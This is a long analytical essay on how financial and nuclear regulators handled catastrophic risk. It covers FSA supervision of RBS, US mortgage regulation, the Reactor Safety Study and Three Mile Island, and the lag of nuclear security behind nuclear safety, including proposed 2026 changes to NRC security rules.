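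Their result is also weaker evidence against long rulebooks than they suggest. The ratios date from the end of 2006, before the largest banks had begun to use the internal credit models that Basel II permitted. RBS, for example, moved to Basel II only in January 2008. Banks therefore calculated the risk-weighted ratios that failed to predict trouble largely under the old 30-page agreement, along with their own models of market risk, which regulators had accepted since 1996. The result is evidence against the risk weights, but it cannot show that Basel II's extra detail made them worse.

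The ranking reversed among the mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed from 2007 onwards. Haldane and Madouros suggest this may be because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. That rule required no more capital for a risky loan than for a safe one, so it may have encouraged banks to buy riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio would also become a worse guide to the largest banks once regulators enforced it strictly.

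The other possible reason is that small banks have simpler businesses, which risk weights can describe fairly well. To explore this, Haldane and Madouros fitted models to random samples of the small banks and used them to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any of the five alone. With 1,000, a single measure of liquidity still did better than all five together. Complicated models therefore need a lot of data even for simple banks, but the exercise doesn't explain why the leverage ratio did so badly among small banks.

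### Conduct work at the Financial Services Authority

The strongest evidence that other work crowded out bank soundness comes from the FSA's papers. Only one of the board's major topics concerned bank soundness. In the reports the board received between January 2006 and July 2007, bank soundness was the subject of one of the chief executive's 110 items and five of the 229 items from the managing director responsible for supervising the major banks. Two of those five concerned the rival bids for ABN AMRO, but they covered how the FSA and the Dutch central bank would divide their responsibilities, not whether the takeover was safe.

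The FSA had reasons for concentrating on conduct. Firms had sold unsuitable pensions, mortgage endowments and investment bonds to large numbers of customers, and the insurer Equitable Life had run into serious trouble. These scandals had identifiable victims and continuing political consequences. The campaign for fair treatment of customers also set deadlines in March and December 2008, and supervisors had to review extensive paperwork and visit firms to check progress.

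The FSA's structure added to the problem. The FSA placed RBS in its retail division because the bank had so many British customers, although RBS also had a large and fast-growing investment bank. The team supervising RBS had almost no resources for overseeing the investment bank.

Crowding out explains only part of the neglect, because the FSA could have made better use of the time it did spend on soundness. In 2005 its supervisors identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk. They considered capping the bank's commercial lending, but because of the FSA's philosophy of supervision, they decided that growth targets were a matter for RBS's own board. Between 2007 and 2010, RBS wrote off £32.5bn on its loans, especially in commercial property, compared with £17.7bn of losses on credit trading.

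The same philosophy led the FSA to give lighter supervision, which it called a "regulatory dividend", to firms that cooperated and appeared well run. RBS received this dividend in 2006 and 2007. The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008.

Former board members told the FSA's reviewers that they had understood the importance of sound banks but had thought the system was stable. The agenda of the board's risk committee supports their account. In November 2005 the committee discussed small firms, consumers' financial skills and mis-selling. It evidently had time for rare catastrophes too, since it considered natural disasters, terrorist attacks and avian flu, but it did not examine bank failure. In April 2007 it discussed losses on US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and noted that the US authorities were fairly optimistic.

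Politicians encouraged this confidence. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, who then ran the Treasury, promised regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The FSA's reviewers thought that proposing tougher capital rules before mid-2007 would almost certainly have brought complaints about damage to London's competitiveness.

The board's later response also suggests that belief mattered more than a shortage of time. Once its members believed that the banks were in danger, they turned to bank liquidity in September 2007, even though both deadlines for the fair-treatment campaign were still ahead. The conduct work may still have delayed them in noticing the danger, since officials with more time for bank soundness might have questioned the general optimism sooner. In its own account, the FSA put mistaken beliefs about financial stability first, along with political pressure for light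 regulation, and treated its combined duties as one of several contributing factors.

Northern Rock, which suffered a run in September 2007, failed for a somewhat different reason. Its supervisors had not properly carried out the FSA's procedures, whereas those at RBS had, with one exception, done what their FSA managers asked of them. When the FSA published its audit of the Northern Rock case in March 2008, its chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was impossible to judge whether acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. At RBS, following the procedures more carefully would probably have changed little, because the procedures relied so heavily on assurances from the bank's managers.

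### American mortgage lending

US regulators put far more people into supervising each large bank than Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), whose chairman told the prime minister in 2005 that it used only a fraction of the resources that US regulators devoted to banks of similar size. The US regulators still missed the danger. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup but did not. Supervisors often kept rating troubled banks as sound until just before the banks collapsed.

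The Commission's main example of failure concerns consumer protection. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 gave the Federal Reserve power to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage lending, even by lenders it did not otherwise supervise, but it did not issue broad rules until July 2008. The Commission described the Federal Reserve as the only body able to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and called its failure to do so pivotal.

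This neglect of an everyday harm contributed to the catastrophe. Lenders paid brokers more for placing borrowers in expensive loans, often without the borrower's knowledge, and made loans that they knew people could not afford. These conduct failures harmed the families who lost their homes. Banks also packaged the loans into securities, and other firms borrowed heavily to buy them. When house prices fell, the losses reached the institutions at the centre of the financial system.

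The Federal Reserve had heard warnings about abusive lending from many sources, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision prevented state regulators from acting against some of the abuses. Federal authorities were doing so little to protect consumers that this work could hardly have crowded out supervision of bank soundness. The American case is closer to neglect of both. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed weak regulation in all areas to faith in self-correcting markets and pressure from a wealthy industry.

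The British and American cases differ in how consumer protection related to catastrophic risk. The FSA's campaign dealt mainly with the sale of financial products to customers, while RBS's worst losses came from commercial property, credit trading and an ill-judged takeover. More effort on fair sales would have done little to prevent those losses. In the United States, the loans that harmed borrowers later weakened the banks, so a rule requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could repay would have protected both. Consumer protection is therefore more likely to help prevent a catastrophe, and less likely to compete with that goal, when the same activity causes both harms.

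### The Inquiry Commission and its critics

The Commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and rejected the defence that regulators had lacked the power to prevent it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, could have required more capital at the big investment banks. The majority did find one serious gap in the law, because in 2000 Congress had barred federal and state regulation of derivatives traded privately between firms, including contracts that insured investors against losses on mortgage securities. The insurance company AIG sold a great deal of this protection without having to set money aside for claims, and the government had to rescue it.

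The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* list two dissents by its four Republican members, one by Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, and the other by Peter Wallison. The first three thought the majority had blamed almost everything without separating essential causes from incidental ones. They pointed out that housing and credit had also boomed in European countries with different regulators, so American deregulation could not be the whole explanation. The collapse of RBS gives this argument some support, since stricter rules for American mortgages would not have prevented its losses on commercial property.

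Regulators could still be at fault under the same comparison, however. Officials in several countries relied on similar capital rules and also believed that markets would correct themselves, so they could easily have made the same mistake under different laws.

Wallison blamed government housing policy. According to the online reference article *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, he argued that federal targets for affordable housing forced Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies with government backing, to lower their standards, and that private lenders followed them into riskier loans because the two companies dominated the market. He also blamed stricter enforcement of the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve the areas from which they take deposits. On this account, the government's pursuit of a social goal clearly undermined its mission to keep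 the financial system safe.

The majority had considered this explanation and found that the evidence was against it. According to CU Times' *Panel concludes that financial crisis was avoidable, blames government and business* (2011), the majority held that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contributed to the crisis but were not its primary cause, and that borrowers fell behind on the two companies' loans much less often than on mortgages securitised by other firms. The Commission also found that the two companies had followed private firms into risky lending, largely to regain market share.

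The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that many subprime lenders were not subject to the Community Reinvestment Act. Loans that covered lenders made in the neighbourhoods the law required them to serve were half as likely to default as similar loans there from independent mortgage companies. These comparisons are difficult to reconcile with Wallison's claim that housing policy was the main cause of the crisis. None of the other three dissenters joined his dissent.

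### Warnings that went unheeded

Some people had seen the danger. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented the paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that fund managers had an incentive to take risks that paid a little extra in most years and caused enormous losses in rare ones, much like the second portfolio in the value-at-risk example. Managers who fear falling behind their rivals may also buy the same assets, and so all lose money together. Rajan warned that these developments might have made a financial meltdown more likely, though still unlikely. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting that the paper's premise was misguided.

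Rajan's concerns had little effect on the official view, even at the IMF. The FSA's reviewers cite the fund's April 2006 stability report as an example of the authoritative opinion that risks to the banking system had fallen. In summer 2007, Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would remain contained.

In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed why the fund had missed the build-up to the crisis. It blamed groupthink, a general belief that a major crisis in rich countries was unlikely, and weak incentives for staff to express contrary views. The IMF had no mis-selling scandals to handle and no duty to protect bank customers. Its economists were free to study threats to the financial system, but most still reached the same reassuring conclusion as the FSA's board.

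## How did nuclear safety regulators treat severe accidents?

American nuclear regulators worried about catastrophe from the start, whereas the FSA's board had assumed that the banking system was stable. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, formed a committee of independent experts to review reactor safety. The physicist Edward Teller led the committee, which proposed surrounding each reactor with empty land. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives its formula:

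distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The rule required an exclusion radius of five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts (0.01 × √250,000). A typical 1970s plant, which produced a million kilowatts of electricity, would have needed at least ten miles. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the isolated site where the government made plutonium for weapons, so regulators had to find another way to decide whether a reactor was safe enough.

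### Designing for a chosen set of accidents

The AEC adopted what engineers now call design-basis regulation. A plant's designers identified the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside electricity, and showed that the plant could withstand them. They did not have to plan for a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. Engineers used their judgement to decide which accidents were credible, without calculating probabilities.

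This approach is practical because a company knows what it has to build and an inspector can check that it has done so. But it also determines which accidents engineers study, and they may give almost no attention to one just outside the list.

In the United States, engineers concentrated on a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the fuel can melt if the reactor loses its water. An American Nuclear Society article describes the large break as the "de facto design basis accident". Years of studies, congressional hearings and field tests then examined whether emergency cooling would work.

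A large break drains the reactor so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond in time, while a small leak develops more slowly and its outcome may depend on the operators. According to the Kemeny Commission's 1979 report on the Three Mile Island accident, regulators and companies came to believe that if they could control a large break, they need not worry about lesser accidents.

Licensing rules narrowed the analysis further by requiring applicants to analyse accidents with a single failure, but not those in which two systems failed independently. The rules also exempted equipment not classed as "safety-related" from most requirements, even when its failure could affect safety.

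### Estimating the chance of a severe accident

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often chains of failures will lead to a serious accident. Analysts start with an initiating event and use a branching diagram called an event tree to trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 a year. It has two backup systems, and each fails one time in 100 when needed.

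| What happens after normal cooling fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First backup fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both backups fail and the fuel overheats | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The serious accident happens about once in 100,000 years. An applicant who followed the single-failure rule would never have had to analyse it.

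Records of a whole safety system failing are rare, so analysts estimate the 1-in-100 figures with a fault tree. They start from the system's failure and work back to possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a maintenance error, for which they have data.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the backups fail independently. Suppose a common cause, such as a fire, also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disabling both. The chance of losing both backups then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the accident happens about once in 9,000 years. A third backup exposed to the same fire would reduce that frequency by less than a tenth. A saboteur could also disable all the backups at once.

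A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how this can happen. It damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra cooling water was a pump intended for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

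Analysts can also leave out an event that could start an accident. Partly for this reason, in a 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about any estimated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC wanted accident probabilities partly because its estimates of the damage were so alarming. A 1957 report described a terrible worst case but did not establish how likely it was. When the AEC tried to update the report in 1965, the consequences looked even worse, because reactors had become larger. A contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC recognised that these figures were unreliable, largely because common causes were hard to estimate, and did not publish the update.

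In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead it. The study took about 60 people three years and cost around $4 million. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that histories of the method tend to make its success look inevitable and pass over the decades of frustration that came first.

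The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor had about a 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With 100 reactors, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 200 a year. Bartel notes that the estimated chance of a melt was higher than people had expected, while the consequences of most accidents were smaller. The study also found that small leaks were much more likely than the large break and could do the same damage, and that operator error added significantly to the risk.

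Officials paid more attention to the reassuring results. The study's executive summary estimated that 100 reactors had a 1 in a million chance each year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, who headed the AEC's regulatory staff, told Rasmussen that the staff thought his team had been optimistic about some consequences but substantially agreed that the risk was very low.

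After complaints in Congress that the summary was misleading, the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, commissioned an outside review. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound but that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates. The team had said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The reviewers blamed poor data, faulty statistics and weak treatment of failures that share a common cause, and they could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. One of the seven members also doubted that the method could show with confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

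The power industry's research institute later replied that the margins might be too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the predictions with operating experience.

This dispute mattered less for the results on small leaks and operator error. Even if every estimate were ten times too low, small leaks would still be far more common than large breaks. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect these results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, though it still considered the study a source of important insights. Even so, a senior NRC official recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff" (Wellock 2011, *The Reactor Safety Study*).

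### The warning at Davis-Besse

By then a reactor had come close to the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had described. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Cooling water escaped, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators apparently took this to mean the reactor had enough water, and they interfered with the emergency cooling. They stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

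Davis-Besse was a precursor, a minor event that shows part of the sequence that could lead to a major accident. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer recognised this in a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident. He wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC alerted the companies that ran the plants.

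### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the pressuriser filling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

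The accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running. But the President's Commission put only part of the blame on them, because their training had not prepared them for such an accident, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The commissioners traced these problems to a "mindset", a word they heard repeatedly in testimony. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, told them that regulators had seen the operator as "a force for good". Regulators had concentrated on equipment and assumed that the people running it could only improve matters.

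The commissioners found that years without a public injury had turned the belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. The industry's record was too short to justify that conviction. At Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the 400 reactor-years of American experience before the accident had only a 2% chance of including one.

The commissioners also used the *Reactor Safety Study* to argue that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within those 400 reactor-years. That is hard to reconcile with a 2% chance of a core melt. The argument is more convincing if they meant small leaks of this kind, most of which would not melt the core.

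Emergency planning gives clearer evidence of neglect. The NRC required plans for only the two miles around the plant, but during the accident its officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. No community within five miles had an emergency plan. The commissioners found that the NRC and the AEC had given emergency planning low priority, partly because they trusted the safeguards and partly because they did not want to alarm the public.

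The harm to health was small. The plant released at most 17 curies of radioactive iodine and retained millions. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. The commissioners calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held even a full meltdown, but they could not be certain.

### How the NRC used what it knew

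Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators worked on severe accidents as well as routine harms, but they put a great deal of effort into one severe accident and too little into more likely ones. Compliance work added to the problem. The President's Commission found the rules so complex that companies and regulators came to equate meeting them with being safe. There were also signs that companies and regulators shared in the neglect. Inspectors often failed to make independent checks, and the NRC rarely used its limited power to impose fines and sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

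The same regulators had funded the research that exposed these gaps. Rasmussen's team drew on AEC staff, national laboratories and years of operating experience, which few outsiders could have assembled. But the fault tree method it used came from aerospace, including the Minuteman missile programme, and the AEC began the study only after pressure from Congress.

The study alone might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had analysed a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer and had not foreseen that operators would misread an instrument and turn off pumps they needed. The warnings after Davis-Besse were more specific, and to act on them, the manufacturer or the NRC only had to send operators clear instructions.

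The Three Mile Island accident restored the method's reputation. Official inquiries recommended using it more widely, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important in licensing, new designs and decisions about what to inspect. The industry founded a body to peer-review plants. The NRC also began to make better use of its records. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 NRC report screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Most of these event reports existed before the accident, but the NRC had no systematic way to look for patterns in them.

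New rules followed more slowly. In 1975, Rasmussen's team identified a total loss of alternating-current power as an important route to a core melt, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Meanwhile, the industry used risk assessment to argue against regulation. A programme it started in 1981 concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely, and Bartel describes these conclusions as part of an effort to prevent new rules.

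### Fukushima

In 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan, followed by an unusually large tsunami. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had emergency power to cool its reactors after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled that power and other vital systems, and three reactor cores melted.

The tsunami was a common cause of failure, like the fire in the event-tree example. Engineers choose the highest water level that a plant must withstand. If all the emergency generators stand at the same height, a flood above that level may disable them all, and adding another generator beside them would give no protection.

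The NRC had already considered this kind of accident. It had issued its rule on total power loss 23 years earlier, and its 1990 study had examined accidents caused by earthquakes and floods. Japanese officials could have learned from this work that losing all power was a danger worth planning for, though not how high a wave to expect on their own coast.

Japan reorganised its nuclear regulator after the accident to free it from competing missions. The United States had already tried this in 1974, when Congress abolished the AEC because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it, and gave regulation to the NRC. Five years later, the President's Commission still found the AEC's promotional outlook among key NRC officials, and a reluctance to apply new safety standards to already licensed plants.

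## Did nuclear security lag behind nuclear safety, and why?

Nuclear safety means protecting against accidents, and nuclear security means protecting against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. The NRC has to provide both for reactors. Governments developed the two separately, even though an accident or sabotage could release the same radioactive material from the same building.

The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of safety experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared nuclear safety and security in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). In the foreword, the group's chairman wrote that the security regime for power plants was "far less developed" than the safety regime. He cited the IAEA's own guidance, which was wide-ranging on safety and comparatively sparse on security. This is good evidence about international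 rules, but it does not show how well any particular plant was guarded.

### Accidents and adversaries

Attackers, unlike earthquakes, may target the weakest plant. Suppose one plant would stop 90% of attacks and another would stop 60%. If attackers chose between them at random, 25% of attacks would succeed. If attackers knew which plant was weaker, they would always choose it, and 40% would succeed. Improving the stronger plant until it stopped 99% of attacks would reduce the success rate of random attacks to 20.5%, but informed attackers would still succeed 40% of the time.

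In the same example, if secrecy keeps attackers from finding out which plant is weaker, their success rate falls from 40% to 25% without any spending on guards. But secrecy also keeps outside experts from finding the weaker plant and complaining about it.

Adversaries adapt, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future. INSAG noted that probabilistic methods are difficult to apply to security, so analysts usually rely on expert judgement. A government typically sets a design basis threat, the strength and type of attack that a plant's operator must be able to defeat. The government must deal with anything stronger, using the police or the armed forces. A design basis threat can narrow operators' attention, as the design-basis accident did in safety.

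Outsiders helped to correct that problem in safety. The *Reactor Safety Study* was public, so independent reviewers could show that it understated its uncertainty. In security, regulators limit such information to a small group, and INSAG advised protecting even the details of a safety study if they could help an attacker. Plant operators share accident reports widely but security reports only with people who need them. The warnings after the Davis-Besse incident failed to reach other plants even though they concerned safety, where information is usually shared openly. A similar warning about security would have been even harder to pass on.

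### Shared protection and conflicting demands

Work on safety has often improved security. A reactor's containment building keeps radioactive material in during an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. Safety rules require backup equipment, so a saboteur would have to disable several systems instead of one. Controls on entry to sensitive areas protect workers from radiation and keep intruders out. Safety engineers know which equipment matters most, so they can tell security staff what to guard.

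After the Fukushima accident, Kim and Kang proposed that operators and regulators plan for accidents and sabotage together. Their recommendations included a more secure emergency electricity supply, which would help whether a flood or a saboteur cut off the normal supply.

In other cases, a measure that helps one field harms the other. Barriers that delay intruders can delay firefighters or block workers' way out. Heavy protective structures can make equipment harder to inspect and maintain. During an attack, security forces might close an area that operators need to enter to keep the reactor safe. INSAG recommended that one management chain at each plant take responsibility for both fields, and that safety and security staff hold joint exercises. It also warned that the two groups tend to have different backgrounds, since many security staff come from the police or the military.

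These conflicts are easiest to resolve before a plant is built. In 1992, an earlier IAEA advisory group said that designers should review a plant's vulnerability to violent attack. That advice came too late for the existing American reactors. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change its security rules, the NRC acknowledged that engineers had designed them "without accounting for security". Engineers had included strong buildings and backup systems to protect against accidents, but operators had to add most security-specific features later.

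This is clearer evidence of a lag than the shortage of international guidance, because it concerns the plants themselves. It also suggests that safety work partly made up for the lack of security work.

### Two international regimes

INSAG listed the main international agreements in each field. The years in the table are those of the texts.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments specific to the field | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994); Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste (1997); code of conduct for research reactors (2004) | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) and its Amendment (2005); convention on nuclear terrorism (2005); UN Security Council resolutions 1373 (2001) and 1540 (2004) |
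| IAEA guidance in 2010 | Wide-ranging | Comparatively sparse, although the first recommendations date from 1972 |
| Usual way of identifying risks | Expert judgement, often with probabilistic assessment | Expert judgement |
| Reports of incidents | Operators share them widely | Operators share them with those who need to know |
| Role of the state | Sets and enforces rules | Also assesses the threat and may have to send armed help |

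Nuclear security has five agreements to nuclear safety's three, and its first convention, from 1980, is 14 years older than the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But that convention was about nuclear material, while INSAG considered sabotage, not theft, the chief security concern at most power plants. The other four security agreements date from 2001 to 2005, when governments were responding to terrorism.

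The newer agreements have also developed slowly. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the parties to the amended convention will hold only their second conference in April 2027, about 22 years after the amendment's text was agreed.

The two fields share some arrangements. INSAG considered two 1986 conventions relevant to both, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on providing help. It also recommended that the IAEA send joint teams to review safety and security. The agency's safety and security advisory groups have since worked more closely, and they published a joint report in 2023. In World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, Anita Nilsson of Chatham House, a London research institute, said that the insights of the 2010 report remained valid despite many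 later developments.

Security also has an international record of incidents, the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. By the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents reported since 1993, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The database covers all kinds of radioactive material, including contaminated goods, so the total supports few conclusions about nuclear weapons or power plants. More than half of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. Regulators can use a pattern like that to decide where to look, much as the NRC used its search for precursors in safety.

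But the record depends on what governments choose to report. In 2024, 32 of the 145 participating states submitted reports, according to UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025). The other 113 may have had no incidents, failed to detect one or chosen not to report one, so a low number of reports does not show that security is good.

### Who pays for the IAEA's security work

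The IAEA is funded through a regular budget, which its members must pay into, and voluntary contributions. A U.S. House resolution, *119 HRES 1210*, describes the agency's Office of Nuclear Security as relying "almost exclusively" on voluntary funding. The EU's 2026 statement mentions both the voluntary Nuclear Security Fund and the regular budget. These descriptions can both be true if the regular budget pays a small part of the cost.

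Few governments contribute consistently to the Nuclear Security Fund. The IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* reports that 48 member states have given money since the fund began, along with the European Union and other organisations. Between 2020 and 2024, the fund had 26 donors, so more than 20 of those states gave nothing in those five years. Individual contributors have given from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million.

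Donors can also decide what the money is for. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes one payment to the fund for work on small modular reactors, the transport of radioactive material and cybersecurity. Even if these projects are worthwhile, the IAEA may struggle to pay for routine work that no donor finds attractive, and it cannot easily hire permanent staff with money that may stop.

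Carlson and Tilemann (2026) trace the IAEA's dependence on voluntary money to limits on its regular budget. Governments eventually held that budget to "zero nominal growth", meaning it did not rise even with inflation. At 3% inflation, a fixed budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Meanwhile, the agency gained members and took on more difficult inspections, including those in Iraq and Iran. Governments that considered a programme vital paid for it separately.

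Those inspections check whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons, a different task from protecting it against thieves. The budget pressure therefore reached well beyond security, and any safety work funded by the regular budget faces the same limit. Security is particularly vulnerable because it has so little regular funding to fall back on.

### The summits and what followed

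A series of Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 brought more political attention to nuclear security. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, credits the summits with strengthening the international organisations that work on the issue. The United States recruited a group of willing countries to act quickly, which avoided the paralysis common in larger organisations. It then did much of the work through the international organisations and used the group to raise voluntary contributions for them.

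The article is a favourable account of an American initiative in an American diplomatic magazine, and it accepts that the risk of nuclear terrorism persists. The summits also did not solve the funding problem. Leaders could raise voluntary contributions while they were meeting, but governments could give less afterwards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, has tried to measure countries' nuclear security in an index. In the sixth edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), the median score of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell by 2.5 points, which NTI reported was the first fall in the index's history. Eleven of these countries also scored lower than in 2020 on international assurances, a measure of what they do to convince others that their security is sound.

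The latest edition appeared alongside the IAEA's 2026 General Conference. *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (NTI, 2026) warns that security risks are growing faster than the world's readiness to manage them and describes the period since the summits as one of "significant backsliding".

NTI bases its scores only partly on how well a country protects its facilities. It also counts the amount of nuclear material, participation in international agreements, political stability and armed conflict. A country could therefore lose points because a war started nearby, even if it had hired more guards. Eight countries increased their stocks of weapons-usable material in the three years before the 2023 edition. This increases the amount that could be stolen, but does not by itself mean that officials were paying less attention to security.

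The index also relies on public information, so a country with strict but secret rules may score worse than one with published rules that it rarely enforces. NTI recalculates earlier scores whenever it changes its method, which makes comparisons over time fairer but does not correct for secrecy. The 2023 decline is good evidence that visible commitments weakened, but weaker evidence about physical security at particular sites.

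### How the United States tests its plants

The United States publishes more about its security rules than one would expect from the international agreements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC formed an Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, and in 2009 it revised its security requirements for power reactors. The revised rules require each plant to have at least ten armed responders and its security force to hold four tactical drills a year. Every member of each shift must also take part in a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack on the plant, once a year.

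These exercises partly make up for the lack of useful attack statistics. But a plant can hold only a few of them, and a few successes prove little. A security force that loses one exercise in five on average still has a 51% chance of winning three in a row (0.8³). The results also depend on how difficult the exercise is, so it matters who writes the scenario.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its rules, including those on security, to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The following February, the agency dropped three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a future underground repository, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported. It had proposed one of them in December 2007. The executive order explains why the NRC abandoned that rule in 2026, but not why the rule was still unfinished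 after 18 years.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a new security inspection programme that would use about half the resources of the old one. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors will concentrate on the most important security operations instead of checking a long list of requirements. Plant owners will contribute more to planning the mock attacks, though the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios. Owners know their plants well, so they may improve the planning, but they also have an interest in passing. The NRC's review is therefore an important safeguard, but the agency will have to carry it out with a smaller programme.

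The agency proposed larger changes in June 2026:

| Requirement | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders at a plant | At least ten | No fixed minimum; the owner determines how many the plant needs |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each shift member's part in a mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Full mock attack organised by the plant | Annual exercises | At least one a year |
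| Review of the security programme | Every two years | Timing depends on risk |

An owner could also rely entirely on the police or other outside forces, with the NRC's prior approval. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

The NRC argues that plants now have mature training programmes and that better technology can replace some of the older requirements. Owners would still have to defend against the design basis threat, but would have more freedom in how they did it. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC announcement (2026) that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". A fixed number of guards may suit some plants badly, particularly new reactors with security built into the design.

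Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long pressed for stricter nuclear regulation, sees the proposal as a way for owners to save money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that local police may arrive late and lack the training to defend a plant. He points out that the NRC recently eliminated the security office it formed after 2001, and he compares the change to an earlier period of "dangerous complacency".

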